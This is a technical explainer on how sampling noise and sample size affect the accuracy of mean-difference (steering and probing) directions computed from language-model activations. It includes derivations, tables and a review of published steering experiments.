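# Estimation noise and sample size in mean-difference directions computed from neural network activations

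## What is a mean-difference direction, and why is it noisy?

A mean-difference direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that points from examples without some trait towards examples with it. The trait can be anything a person can label, such as positive sentiment, a false statement or a refusal. To compute the vector, researchers run the network on both kinds of example, average the activations over each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is also called a difference-of-means or diff-in-means vector, and often a steering vector when it is used to change what the network writes. Because each average uses a limited number of examples, each of the vector's thousands of coordinates has a small sampling error. Together, these errors form a vector that can be many times longer than the real difference between the groups.

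### Activations and contrast pairs

Most work on these vectors concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of d numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position. Researchers usually record it in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual stream as the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks so far. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, worked with Llama 2-7B-Chat, where d is 4,096. Each example is then a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a few hundred examples form a cloud of points.

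Write a⁺ for the activation of an example with the trait and a⁻ for one without it. With n examples in each group, the unpaired version is

v = (a⁺₁ + … + a⁺ₙ)/n − (a⁻₁ + … + a⁻ₙ)/n

The groups can be two unrelated datasets, and if their sizes differ, each average uses its own count. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the average over the whole dataset as a common fallback when no matched counterexamples exist. With enough data, the resulting vector points the same way as the difference between examples with and without the trait, but it is shorter because the trait examples are included in both averages.

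The paired version uses contrast pairs, two inputs alike except for the trait:

v = [(a⁺₁ − a⁻₁) + … + (a⁺ₙ − a⁻ₙ)]/n

In one of Braun's pairs, the model must choose between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one, and the activation comes from the position of that letter. Averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the same vector as subtracting one group's mean from the other's on the same examples, since the order of the additions and subtractions makes no difference. Pairing helps because the two members share their wording and topic, so much of the variation that would otherwise separate the groups by accident cancels in the subtraction. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends contrasts within the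 same input for a related reason, to reduce confounding by content.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that people also use "difference of means" loosely for other quantities, such as the leading principal component of the pair differences (the axis along which they vary most) or the difference between a single pair of activations, with no averaging. A single pair is the case n = 1, so its difference contains the full noise of both activations.

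Current sample sizes are modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs to build a direction for whether a model is being evaluated, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 per behaviour. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 per concept, and Braun used 250.

### Reading and steering

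People use the finished vector to read a trait from activations or to steer the network towards it. To read a trait, they project an activation onto the direction by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, and they treat a high total as a sign of the trait. They usually grade this probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the trait scores above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A fair grade needs held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to compute the direction. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs, to push its output towards the trait.

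The best direction for reading a concept from activations need not be the best for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions between the plain mean difference and a version corrected for how the examples vary within each group, then tested the range on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In every model, the best direction for reading differed from the best for steering, and steering worked better with directions closer to the plain mean difference. Poor results in reading are therefore weak evidence against using a direction for steering, and vice versa. The corrected version is better for reading because it gives less weight to axes along which both groups vary widely. It also takes more data to estimate, because it requires the noise covariance Σ, a table of how every pair of coordinates varies together, while the mean difference requires only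 two averages.

In both uses, the vector's direction matters most. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, rescale each vector to length 1 and set the steering strength separately. The standard measure of how closely two vectors agree in direction is cosine similarity, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

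### What a weak trait looks like

Let δ be the difference in means that unlimited examples from the same source would give. Its direction is the true direction, and the effect size D is its length divided by the standard deviation of the noise along one dimension. Along the true direction, the two sets of activations barely overlap at D = 5 and mostly overlap at D = 0.5.

If two groups' means are half a unit apart and the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 and independent in each of 4,096 dimensions, a typical example lies 64 units from its own group's mean (own calculation, as are the figures below). Two examples from the same group are typically 90.510 units apart, and two from different groups 90.511. Even along the true direction, which separates the groups best under these assumptions, the two distributions share 80% of their area. The best possible probe would have an AUROC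 of 0.64 and would classify about 60% of examples correctly.

How well the two groups separate varies widely between real traits. Braun projected activations for each of 36 behaviours onto that behaviour's mean-difference line. The two groups separated completely for behaviours that steering changed easily, but overlapped and spread widely for those it hardly changed. They overlapped even though the projected examples were the same ones used to compute the vectors, which makes the groups look more separate than they would on new examples.

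*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) defines a related measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the noise variance summed over all dimensions and both classes. For the weak trait above, the SNR computed from the true δ is 0.25/8,192, or about 0.00003.

### How small errors add up

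Suppose we estimate that weak trait from n = 100 examples per group (own calculation, same assumptions). Each coordinate has standard deviation 1, so each group's average has a standard error of 0.1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.01 + 0.01), so each coordinate of the estimate is typically off by about 0.14.

The error in each coordinate is small, but the squared errors add up across 4,096 coordinates. Vaswani's university lecture notes, *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML*, state that a random vector with unit variance in every coordinate has an expected squared length equal to the number of dimensions. Here each coordinate has variance 0.02, so the expected squared length is 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82. The error vector is therefore about 9 units long, compared with 0.5 units for the signal.

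The estimate is quite good along the true direction, with a signal of 0.5 and an error of 0.14. Most of the error comes from the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it, each of which has the same error of 0.14 but no signal.

The length of the estimated vector barely helps to tell a real trait from noise. It would be about 9.05 units without the trait and is about 9.06 with it, while chance alone moves it by about 0.1 from one sample to the next. The example assumes equal noise in every dimension, which real activations do not have, but the formula for the expected squared error does not require it. For independent examples and two equally noisy groups, the expected squared error is 2T/n, where T, the trace of Σ, is the total noise variance over all dimensions.

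### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

The error almost never points along the signal, because two random vectors rarely point in roughly the same direction in thousands of dimensions, though they often do in a plane. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why with a short derivation. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

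For d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so the angle between them is typically within one degree of perpendicular. Even a small cosine can therefore be far larger than chance would produce. Zeng and colleagues computed vectors for the same concept from text and from images in UniAR, a model that generates both, and compared their cosines with this baseline. The cosine for emotion was 0.47, about 30 standard deviations above zero. For object size it was −0.02, which is within the normal range for two random directions.

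The 1/√d rule applies to random directions and fails badly for raw activations. In the middle layers of UniAR, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between randomly chosen text activations, because the activations share a large offset. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels this offset. But if the noise is concentrated in a few dimensions, even two mean differences that are pure noise will agree more than the rule predicts.

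In the weak-trait example, the error has length 9 and is nearly perpendicular to the signal, which has length 0.5. The estimate is the sum of the two, so its cosine with the true direction is only about 0.5/9.06, or 0.055.

### Noise and confounds

Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples per group would cut the error in the example from 9 to 0.9, which is still longer than the signal. Braun measured the effect of sample size by comparing a reference vector from 500 pairs with vectors from smaller subsets of those pairs. Agreement rose with subset size, and with 100 pairs the cosine was above 0.9 for most of the 36 behaviours. Because the subsets overlap with the reference set, even pure noise would have given a cosine of about 0.45 (own calculation, the square root of 100/500), but that is well below the observed values. Most of these behaviours evidently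 have a much stronger signal than the weak trait above.

A confound is a property other than the trait that differs between the two groups on average. It causes a different kind of error from noise. If the texts with the trait are longer, for example, δ includes the difference in length, and using more examples only makes the estimate of δ more precise. The "true direction" is the direction the data source would give with unlimited examples, whether or not it represents only the trait.

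Testing a direction on a different subject area exposes some confounds. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, trained difference-of-means probes to distinguish sound from specious descriptions of a research method in one field and tested them in another. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92 in the two models, so they were not relying only on the vocabulary of one field. This test would still miss a confound present in every field, such as a consistent difference in length. Format can also be a confound. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) compares benchmark-style test prompts with casual user prompts, matched for length, and reports that probes trained on this contrast trivially reach nearly 100% accuracy through format alone.

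Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound. For ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics, then computed each concept's average minus the average over all classes. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and their steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The experimenters knew which direction to delete because they had the topic labels, but outside such an experiment nobody has a complete list of the directions to delete.

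Balancing the data helps with confounds that someone has thought of. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised whether the letter A or B stood for the trait, so that the vector would not simply encode the letter. For many datasets, the strength of steering on a given question still depended heavily on which letter stood for the trait.

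### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Testing whether the groups differ at all means testing only whether δ is zero. Even with clear evidence that δ is not zero, the estimate of its direction can be very poor, and the difference could come from either the trait or a confound.

An estimated direction is accurate if it has a high cosine with the true direction, but nobody can observe the true direction in a real network. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore used synthetic activations in which they had set the feature's direction themselves. In these activations, SNR correlated strongly with the accuracy of the estimate (a rank correlation of 0.91), which makes it a useful indirect measure of accuracy.

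Whether the direction is better than a random one is a much easier test, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of only 0.016 with the true direction. With 100 examples per group, the estimate for the weak trait passes on average, with a cosine of 0.055. But it is still about 87 degrees from the true direction, and a steering step of length 1 along it moves the activation only 0.055 units towards the trait.

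## How close does the estimate come to the true direction?

With 100 examples per group, the estimated direction for the weak trait has a cosine of only 0.055 with the true direction. When the noise spreads over many dimensions, a general formula predicts this cosine from the squared length of δ, the total noise variance T and the number of examples n.

### Deriving the angle

Write the estimated vector as v = δ + e, where e is the sampling error. Part of the error lies along the true direction, and we can call its signed length e₁. The rest is perpendicular to the true direction and has length e₂. The estimate therefore has length |δ| + e₁ along the true direction, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared total length is (|δ| + e₁)² + e₂². Dividing the squared length along the true direction by the squared total length gives the squared cosine:

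cos² = (|δ| + e₁)² / [(|δ| + e₁)² + e₂²]

This is exact, but e₁ and e₂ change with every sample. Since e₁ is the error in a single direction, it is usually small compared with |δ|, and we can drop it. The squared perpendicular error, e₂², is a sum of squared errors over thousands of directions. Large and small errors balance out, so the sum stays close to its average.

The whole error has an expected squared length of 2T/n, with T/n from each group's mean. Nearly all of this is perpendicular to the true direction, so

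cos² ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2T/n)

For the weak trait, this is 0.25/(0.25 + 81.92), or 0.00304, and its square root is 0.055. The neglected e₁ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with a signal of 0.5, so the cosine typically falls between 0.04 and 0.07 (own calculation). If the groups differ in size or noise, 2T/n becomes T⁺/n⁺ + T⁻/n⁻, with each group's own variance and count.

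Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, confirmed the 1/n behaviour for concept activation vectors, which usually come from training a linear classifier to distinguish examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from randomly chosen examples. They proved that the vector's total variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and derived the same rate for the difference of means. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data roughly matched this rate.

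They redrew only the random examples and kept the concept examples fixed, so their variance leaves out the error from the concept group. Adding more random examples doesn't reduce that error. With 50 concept examples, which they give as the average in a widely used image dataset, its variance is T/50. A balanced design with 100 examples per group has the same error variance (own calculation). A vector can therefore be nearly the same in every run and still be far from the true direction.

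For contrast pairs, let T_Δ be the total variance of the differences within pairs. Averaging n of these differences gives

cos² ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + T_Δ/n)

If the two members of a pair have independent noise, T_Δ equals 2T and the two formulas agree. If their noise has a correlation of 0.9 in every dimension, T_Δ is 0.2T, and 100 pairs give as accurate an estimate as 1,000 unpaired examples per group (own calculation).

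Statisticians derived the same formula in a different way. Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, studied a family of directions that includes the mean difference. Jung held the number of examples fixed and let the number of dimensions grow without limit, with the squared signal and the total noise growing in proportion to the number of dimensions. The squared cosine then converges to δ²/(δ² + σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂), where δ² is the squared mean difference per dimension, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise variances per dimension. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the number of dimensions gives the formula for two unequal groups. Jung credits the result for the plain mean difference to Qiao and colleagues (2010).

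The same theorem also shows that, if the groups have equal sizes and equal noise, the chance of classifying a new example correctly tends to 100% for any signal that grows with the dimension, even though the angle between the estimate and the true direction does not shrink to zero. In a finite example with 20 examples per group, unit noise in 4,096 dimensions and a mean difference 6.4 units long, the estimate has a cosine of 0.30 with the true direction, which puts it more than 70 degrees off. Its AUROC for detecting the trait on held-out data is still 0.91 (own calculation, Gaussian noise).

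### When a few dimensions dominate the noise

The derivation assumes that the total squared error stays close to its average. This fails when the effective dimension is small. A few dimensions then hold most of the noise variance, so there are too few errors to average out. Jung's theorem excludes such cases by assumption.

Suppose one dimension holds 90% of the total variance, and δ is perpendicular to it and just long enough for the formula to predict a cosine of 0.71. With 100 examples per group, the median cosine is 0.81, and the middle 80% of samples range from 0.53 to 0.95 (own calculation, Gaussian noise). The cosine depends mostly on the size of the error along that dimension. Jung conjectured that one dominant dimension makes estimates better than the theorem predicts. The simulations supported this, but Jung had no proof.

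The estimate varies even more if δ lies along the noisy dimension, because the error term e₁ is then nearly as large as the signal. Most samples still give a cosine above 0.9, but in about one in seven the error is opposite to the signal and larger than it, so the estimate points backwards (own calculation, same figures).

Multiple-choice data can create a dominant dimension of this kind. Bhattarai and Alhanai randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two answers in each pair, so each pair's difference includes the difference between the letters, with a random sign. If the letter difference points roughly the same way in every pair, averaging over 100 pairs leaves about a tenth of its length (own calculation). Using each assignment for exactly half the pairs would remove this remainder.

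### How many examples a given accuracy takes

For two equally noisy groups, the SNR is |δ|²/2T. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 2T gives

cos² ≈ SNR / (SNR + 1/n)

When n = 1/SNR, the squared cosine is one half, so the cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. Below that sample size, the cosine grows roughly as the square root of n, so doubling it takes four times as many examples. Above it, each further gain of the same size in cosine takes more additional examples than the last.

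The table shows the formula's results for the weak trait (effect size D = 0.5) and for a trait ten times as strong. The values were calculated for this report, assuming equal noise in each of 4,096 dimensions.

| Cosine with the true direction | n as a multiple of 1/SNR | Examples per group, D = 0.5 | Examples per group, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 33,000 | 330 |
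| 0.90 | 4.3 | 140,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.95 | 9.3 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 1.6 million | 16,000 |

With equal noise, 1/SNR is 2d/D². A trait half as strong therefore needs four times as many examples, and a model with twice as many dimensions but the same D needs twice as many.

### Why the measured SNR is too high

These figures use the true δ, which nobody knows. In practice, researchers put the estimated vector into the SNR formula, and the estimate is longer than δ because it includes the error. Its expected squared length is |δ|² + 2T/n. Dividing by 2T gives

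measured SNR ≈ true SNR + 1/n

Jung's paper gives the matching limit for the squared length of the estimated difference. Even with no trait, the measured SNR is about 0.06 with 16 examples per group, 0.01 with 100, and 0.002 with 500.

Comparing estimated SNRs between datasets of different sizes is therefore misleading. If two traits both have a true SNR of 0.01, the estimate will be about 0.03 with 50 examples per group and about 0.012 with 500. The smaller dataset gives the higher SNR estimate, but its estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true one, compared with 0.91 for the larger dataset (own calculation).

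Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, observed a pattern that fits this bias. They built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B from varying numbers of examples. As they added examples, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, yet steering improved. They attributed the shrinkage to regression to the mean, and the formula for squared length predicts it even if the trait doesn't change. They also found that vectors from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before the text deteriorated. Sampling error could explain this too, because adding the raw vector moves an activation by about |δ| along the true direction at any sample size, while the push in irrelevant directions shrinks as n grows.

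The simplest correction is to subtract 1/n from the measured SNR, S. The formula for the angle then becomes cos² ≈ 1 − 1/(nS). For example, a measured SNR of 0.03 from 50 examples per group gives cos² ≈ 1 − 1/1.5, or one third.

Statisticians can remove the bias more directly. The squared length of a mean is the average of the dot products between all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. Noise in two independent examples averages out of their product, but an example's product with itself includes its squared noise, which is never negative and so doesn't average out. These self-products cause the whole bias, and Chen and Qin (2010) left them out in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) confirms that the resulting statistic is an unbiased estimate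 of the squared length of the mean difference.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they measure distances between patterns of brain activity. *Representational models* (2017) describes how squared noise inflates these distances. Its remedy is to compute the difference vector separately in two independent parts of the data and take the dot product of the two results, so that no noise term is multiplied by itself. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) adds that the inflation varies when measurements of some conditions are noisier than others, which can create a false pattern among the distances. The same problem arises when comparing SNR across datasets with different numbers of examples.

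With contrast pairs, subtracting a full 1/n can overcorrect. Bhattarai and Alhanai's SNR divides by the variances of the two classes, but the error in a paired estimate depends on T_Δ. If the two members of a pair share much of their noise, T_Δ is smaller than 2T and the bias is less than 1/n. Averaging the products of differences from distinct pairs avoids the need to know the size of the bias.

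Correcting the bias does not remove the random variation. For the weak trait with 100 examples per group, the corrected SNR has the right average, 0.00003, but its standard deviation is 0.0002, about seven times as large (own calculation), so many samples will give a negative value. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

### Braun's convergence experiment

To find how many pairs are needed for a stable vector, Braun compared vectors computed from subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. The activations came from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and Braun ran 25 random trials at each subset size. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets.

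In a second run, with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs, Braun ranked the datasets by how well steering worked. The direction estimates generally converged more slowly for the less steerable datasets.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the scores. If the data were pure noise, a subset of m pairs would still score √(m/500), which rises from 0.17 at 15 pairs to 0.55 at 150. A score that rises steadily with subset size is therefore not evidence of a signal. The spread between the 25 trials doesn't reveal the reference's error either, because every trial uses the same reference.

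We can correct for the overlap (own calculation, assuming independent pairs and noise spread over many dimensions). On average, the product of the subset vector and the reference vector equals the squared length of the reference. Their cosine is therefore the length of the reference divided by the length of the subset vector. Putting the expected lengths into the paired formula gives

(cosine with the true direction)² ≈ (c² − m/500) / (1 − m/500)

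where c is the measured cosine between the subset and the reference. At 100 pairs, a measured 0.90 implies (0.81 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.76, and so a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction. At 150 pairs, a measured 0.95 implies about 0.93. Braun's conclusion survives the correction for most datasets. For a weak signal the correction is much larger, and a measured 0.60 at 150 pairs would imply only 0.29.

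Braun also divided the length of each pair difference by the length of the vector averaged over all 500 pairs. Averaging cancels whatever the pairs do not share, so a high ratio means that they have little in common. The typical ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, while pure noise would have given about 22, the square root of 500. A dataset that only just reaches 0.90 at 100 pairs should have a ratio of about 5.5 (own calculation), so the two measurements are consistent.

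Sampling error also cannot explain most of the steering failures in that study. With the 250 pairs Braun used for steering, even the dataset that only just reaches 0.90 at 100 pairs would have a vector with a cosine of about 0.94 with its true direction (own calculation), so extra pairs could have improved the direction only slightly. Yet steering moved roughly a third of all test samples away from the intended answer, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Braun argues that steering fails because a single direction represents some behaviours poorly.

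### Why these results do not carry over to weak traits

Braun's pairs make the signal unusually easy to estimate because the two copies of each question differ only in the answer token, and Braun recorded the activation at that token. The subtraction leaves only the difference between the model's responses to the two answer tokens. A slight change of tone is spread across a paragraph, so there is no single token at which to record it, and two paragraphs that differ in tone usually differ in many other ways too.

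For a dataset that only just reaches 0.90 at 100 pairs, |δ|²/T_Δ (the paired counterpart of SNR) is about 0.032, roughly 1,000 times the SNR of the weak trait. The weak trait would need about 105,000 examples per group to match the accuracy that this dataset reaches with 100 pairs (own calculation).

Even for the same behaviours, the number of pairs needed depends on how the experimenter builds the contrast. Braun also tried prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, with no answer token added. For most datasets, vectors from 10 such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference. The overlap between these pairs and those used for the reference hardly matters here, since pure noise would give a cosine of 0.14. One likely reason so few pairs suffice is that they all contain the same two instructions, and so the same difference in wording.

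These faster-converging vectors did not steer better overall. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Each way of building the contrast has its own δ, so fast convergence shows only that the estimate is close to that δ.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that with 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same prompt type varied enough to hide the differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated vectors had cosines above 0.99. That is higher than independent samples would give for the datasets that converge more slowly. A dataset that only just reaches 0.90 at 100 pairs should give about 0.89 between two separate sets of 250 (own calculation). The repeated samples may have shared examples, or the figure may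 describe the prompts that converge faster.

### Does a higher SNR mean better steering?

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested how well SNR predicts steering in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and its SNR, and the other half to measure steerability. For each test question, they measured the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one as the difference between the two answers' logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens). Steerability is the rate at which the average preference rises as the steering multiplier increases.

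SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across all combinations of model, dataset and layer, and 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for differences between layers, and the same after controlling instead for differences between datasets. SNR was a somewhat better predictor of steerability overall than the average cosine between individual pair differences and the steering vector.

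The SNR was not corrected for sample size, but the bias was probably small in the persona datasets. Braun reports 1,000 samples per dataset for the collection they come from. Half of that is 500 pairs, which gives a bias of at most about 0.002.

Dividing by the noise mattered most in the Llama models. On the persona datasets, the squared length of the vector alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. Using SNR raised the Llama correlations to 0.70 and 0.65. A few extreme values may have affected the Llama results for vector length, because the rank correlations were higher, at 0.49 and 0.44. Bas and Novak's measure of the separation between positive and negative examples did not divide by noise, which may explain why they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between it and steering quality in Llama 3.1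 8B. This comparison is tentative because they describe the measure sometimes as a difference in activations and sometimes as a difference in trait expression.

To find out why SNR predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai used synthetic activations, where SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the direction. Each activation combined the known feature with 20 to 120 active background features in 512 to 5,120 dimensions. Over 6,000 runs, they varied the gap between the two classes and how much the features overlapped. When they computed the correlation separately for each fixed arrangement of features, the median was 0.92.

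The angle formula predicts such a close relationship. Every run used 400 pairs, so the bias was nearly the same in each, and a higher measured SNR should mean a more accurate direction. The formula also predicts accuracies from below 0.1, for the smallest gap and the most background features, to about 0.85, for the largest gap and the fewest background features (own calculation from the experiment's settings). The experiment is a useful check that the relationship holds with sparse, overlapping features, but it does not test different sample sizes. With fewer examples, the measured SNR rises while the accuracy of the direction falls, so mixing sample sizes would weaken the correlation.

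In real models, the correlation with steerability may arise because a high SNR makes the estimated direction more accurate. But Bhattarai and Alhanai added the vector at its original length, so a trait with a larger δ also receives a bigger push for the same multiplier. They also point out that an unknown third factor could drive both accuracy and steerability. For example, a model that represents a behaviour clearly might have both a high SNR and outputs that are easy to change.

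Changing only the number of examples would help to separate these explanations, because it changes the accuracy of the estimate but not the behaviour or its δ. Bas and Novak did something close to this when they compared sample sizes, and found that steering improved with more examples. They tried a range of steering strengths at each size, so differences in vector length are less likely to explain the improvement. Their result supports the view that accuracy itself matters, but they did not measure how close the vectors came to a common direction, so it does not show how much of the 0.76 correlation is due to accuracy.

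## How many examples does it take to beat a random direction?

If noise is equal in all dimensions, the estimated direction beats a random one once each class has about 8/D² examples, regardless of the number of dimensions. For the weak trait (D = 0.5), that is 32 examples per class. In 4,096 dimensions, showing that the two classes differ at all takes about 1,800 examples per class, and estimating the direction to within 45 degrees takes about 33,000.

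### Deriving the thresholds

We measure length in units of the noise standard deviation along one dimension, so δ has length D. While the estimate is still mostly noise, its cosine with the true direction is about D√(n/(2d)), by the angle formula. A random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√d. The estimate reaches twice that value at n = 8/D², which doesn't depend on d because extra dimensions lower both cosines by the same factor.

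At this sample size in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate's cosine averages 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across samples (own calculation for Gaussian noise, as are all unsourced figures below). It exceeds the cosine of a random direction 92% of the time, or 85% if the random direction is first flipped to point towards the trait.

Detecting a difference is a separate problem, and its difficulty depends on whether the experimenter already has a direction to test. The thresholds here are for a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of samples when δ is zero (the 5% level) and detects a nonzero δ in 80% of samples (80% power).

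Suppose the direction the experimenter fixed in advance is the true one. Projecting every activation onto it reduces the problem to one dimension. The true difference between the two groups' mean projections is D, and the observed difference has a standard error of √(2/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.64 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed this in 80% of samples, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting D equal to 2.49 × √(2/n) gives n ≈ 12.4/D².

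Without a direction, the test can use only the length of the mean difference. It can subtract the error's average squared length, 2d/n, but not the random variation around that average, which has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. The trait adds D² to the squared length. Setting D² equal to 2.49 times this standard deviation gives n ≈ 7√d/D². In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) derive the matching formula for power when the signal is weak, Φ(−1.64 + nD²/√(8d)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

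The estimated direction reaches a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction at 1/SNR examples per class, or 2d/D². The table gives the rounded number of examples per class for all four thresholds at d = 4,096.

| Effect size D | Beat a random direction (8/D²) | Detect along the true direction, fixed in advance (12.4/D²) | Detect with no direction given (7√d/D²) | Reach a cosine of 0.71 (2d/D²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
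| 0.2 | 200 | 310 | 11,000 | 205,000 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 49 | 1,800 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 450 | 8,200 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 110 | 2,000 |

The entries of 2 and 3 in the last row are nominal, since with so few examples the noise level is itself uncertain.

In 4,096 dimensions, not knowing the direction multiplies the number of examples needed for detection by 36. This factor grows with √d, so it doubles in a model with four times as many dimensions. Even a poor guess at the direction can therefore help. Testing along a direction fixed in advance, whose cosine with the true direction is c, takes 12.4/(Dc)² examples per class. This is fewer than the test without a direction takes as long as c is above about 0.17, which means the guess can be up to about 80 degrees off. The guess has to come from other data or from theory, because a direction computed from the examples under test already contains their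 noise.

The formulas also give the minimum D a trait needs at a given sample size. With 100 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate beats a random direction if D is above 0.28. The test without a direction reliably detects a difference only if D is above 2.1, and the estimate comes within 45 degrees of the true direction only if D is above 9. With 16 pairs, the number used in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, these thresholds rise to 0.7, 5.3 and 23 if the two members of a pair have independent noise.

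Many of the behaviours that people steer are strong enough for samples of this size. A dataset that just reaches a cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs in Braun's convergence experiment has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a trait with D ≈ 16. About 31 pairs would bring its estimate within 45 degrees, and detection would take only a handful. This comparison assumes equal noise in all dimensions, which is surely false for Llama 2, so the detection figure is less certain than the 45-degree figure.

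### Why a direction can be better than random before anyone can show it

For the weak trait with 32 examples per class, the estimate usually beats a random direction. But the test without a direction would detect the difference in only 5.5% of samples, barely above its false-alarm rate.

Comparing the estimate with a random direction requires knowing the true direction. Along that direction, the error is only 0.25 at this sample size, against a signal of 0.5. An experimenter who doesn't know the true direction can use only the estimate's length. The squared length, minus the average error, has an expected value of 0.25 (the square of the signal) and a standard deviation of 5.7. With 1,800 examples per class, the standard deviation falls to 0.10, which is small enough for the signal to be detected.

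Failing to detect a difference is therefore only weak evidence that the direction is no better than random. If the trait is real, the direction may well be better. But even at the detection threshold, the estimate in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only 0.23 with the true direction, an angle of about 77 degrees, whatever the value of D. The angle is larger in higher dimensions, because the detection threshold grows with √d while the error in the direction grows with d.

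### From cosine to held-out AUROC

A direction's cosine with the true direction determines how well it separates new examples. Scale the estimated direction to length 1 and project held-out activations onto it. The scores of both classes then have a standard deviation of 1, and their averages differ by D × cosine. If we draw one example from each class, the difference between their scores has that average and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the example with the trait scores higher is therefore

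AUROC = Φ(D × cosine / √2)

When D = 1, the detection threshold in 4,096 dimensions is 450 examples per class. At that sample size, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.23 with the true direction, which gives a held-out AUROC of about 0.56. The true direction would reach 0.76. A random direction with a typical cosine of 1/64 reaches 0.504 if it points towards the trait and 0.496 if it points away.

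The next table gives the held-out AUROC at each threshold for d = 4,096. The values for a random direction assume a typical cosine and the favourable sign.

| Effect size D | Random direction | Estimate at 8/D² | Estimate at 7√d/D² | Estimate at 2d/D² | True direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.532 | 0.599 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.564 | 0.691 | 0.760 |
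| 2 | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.921 |

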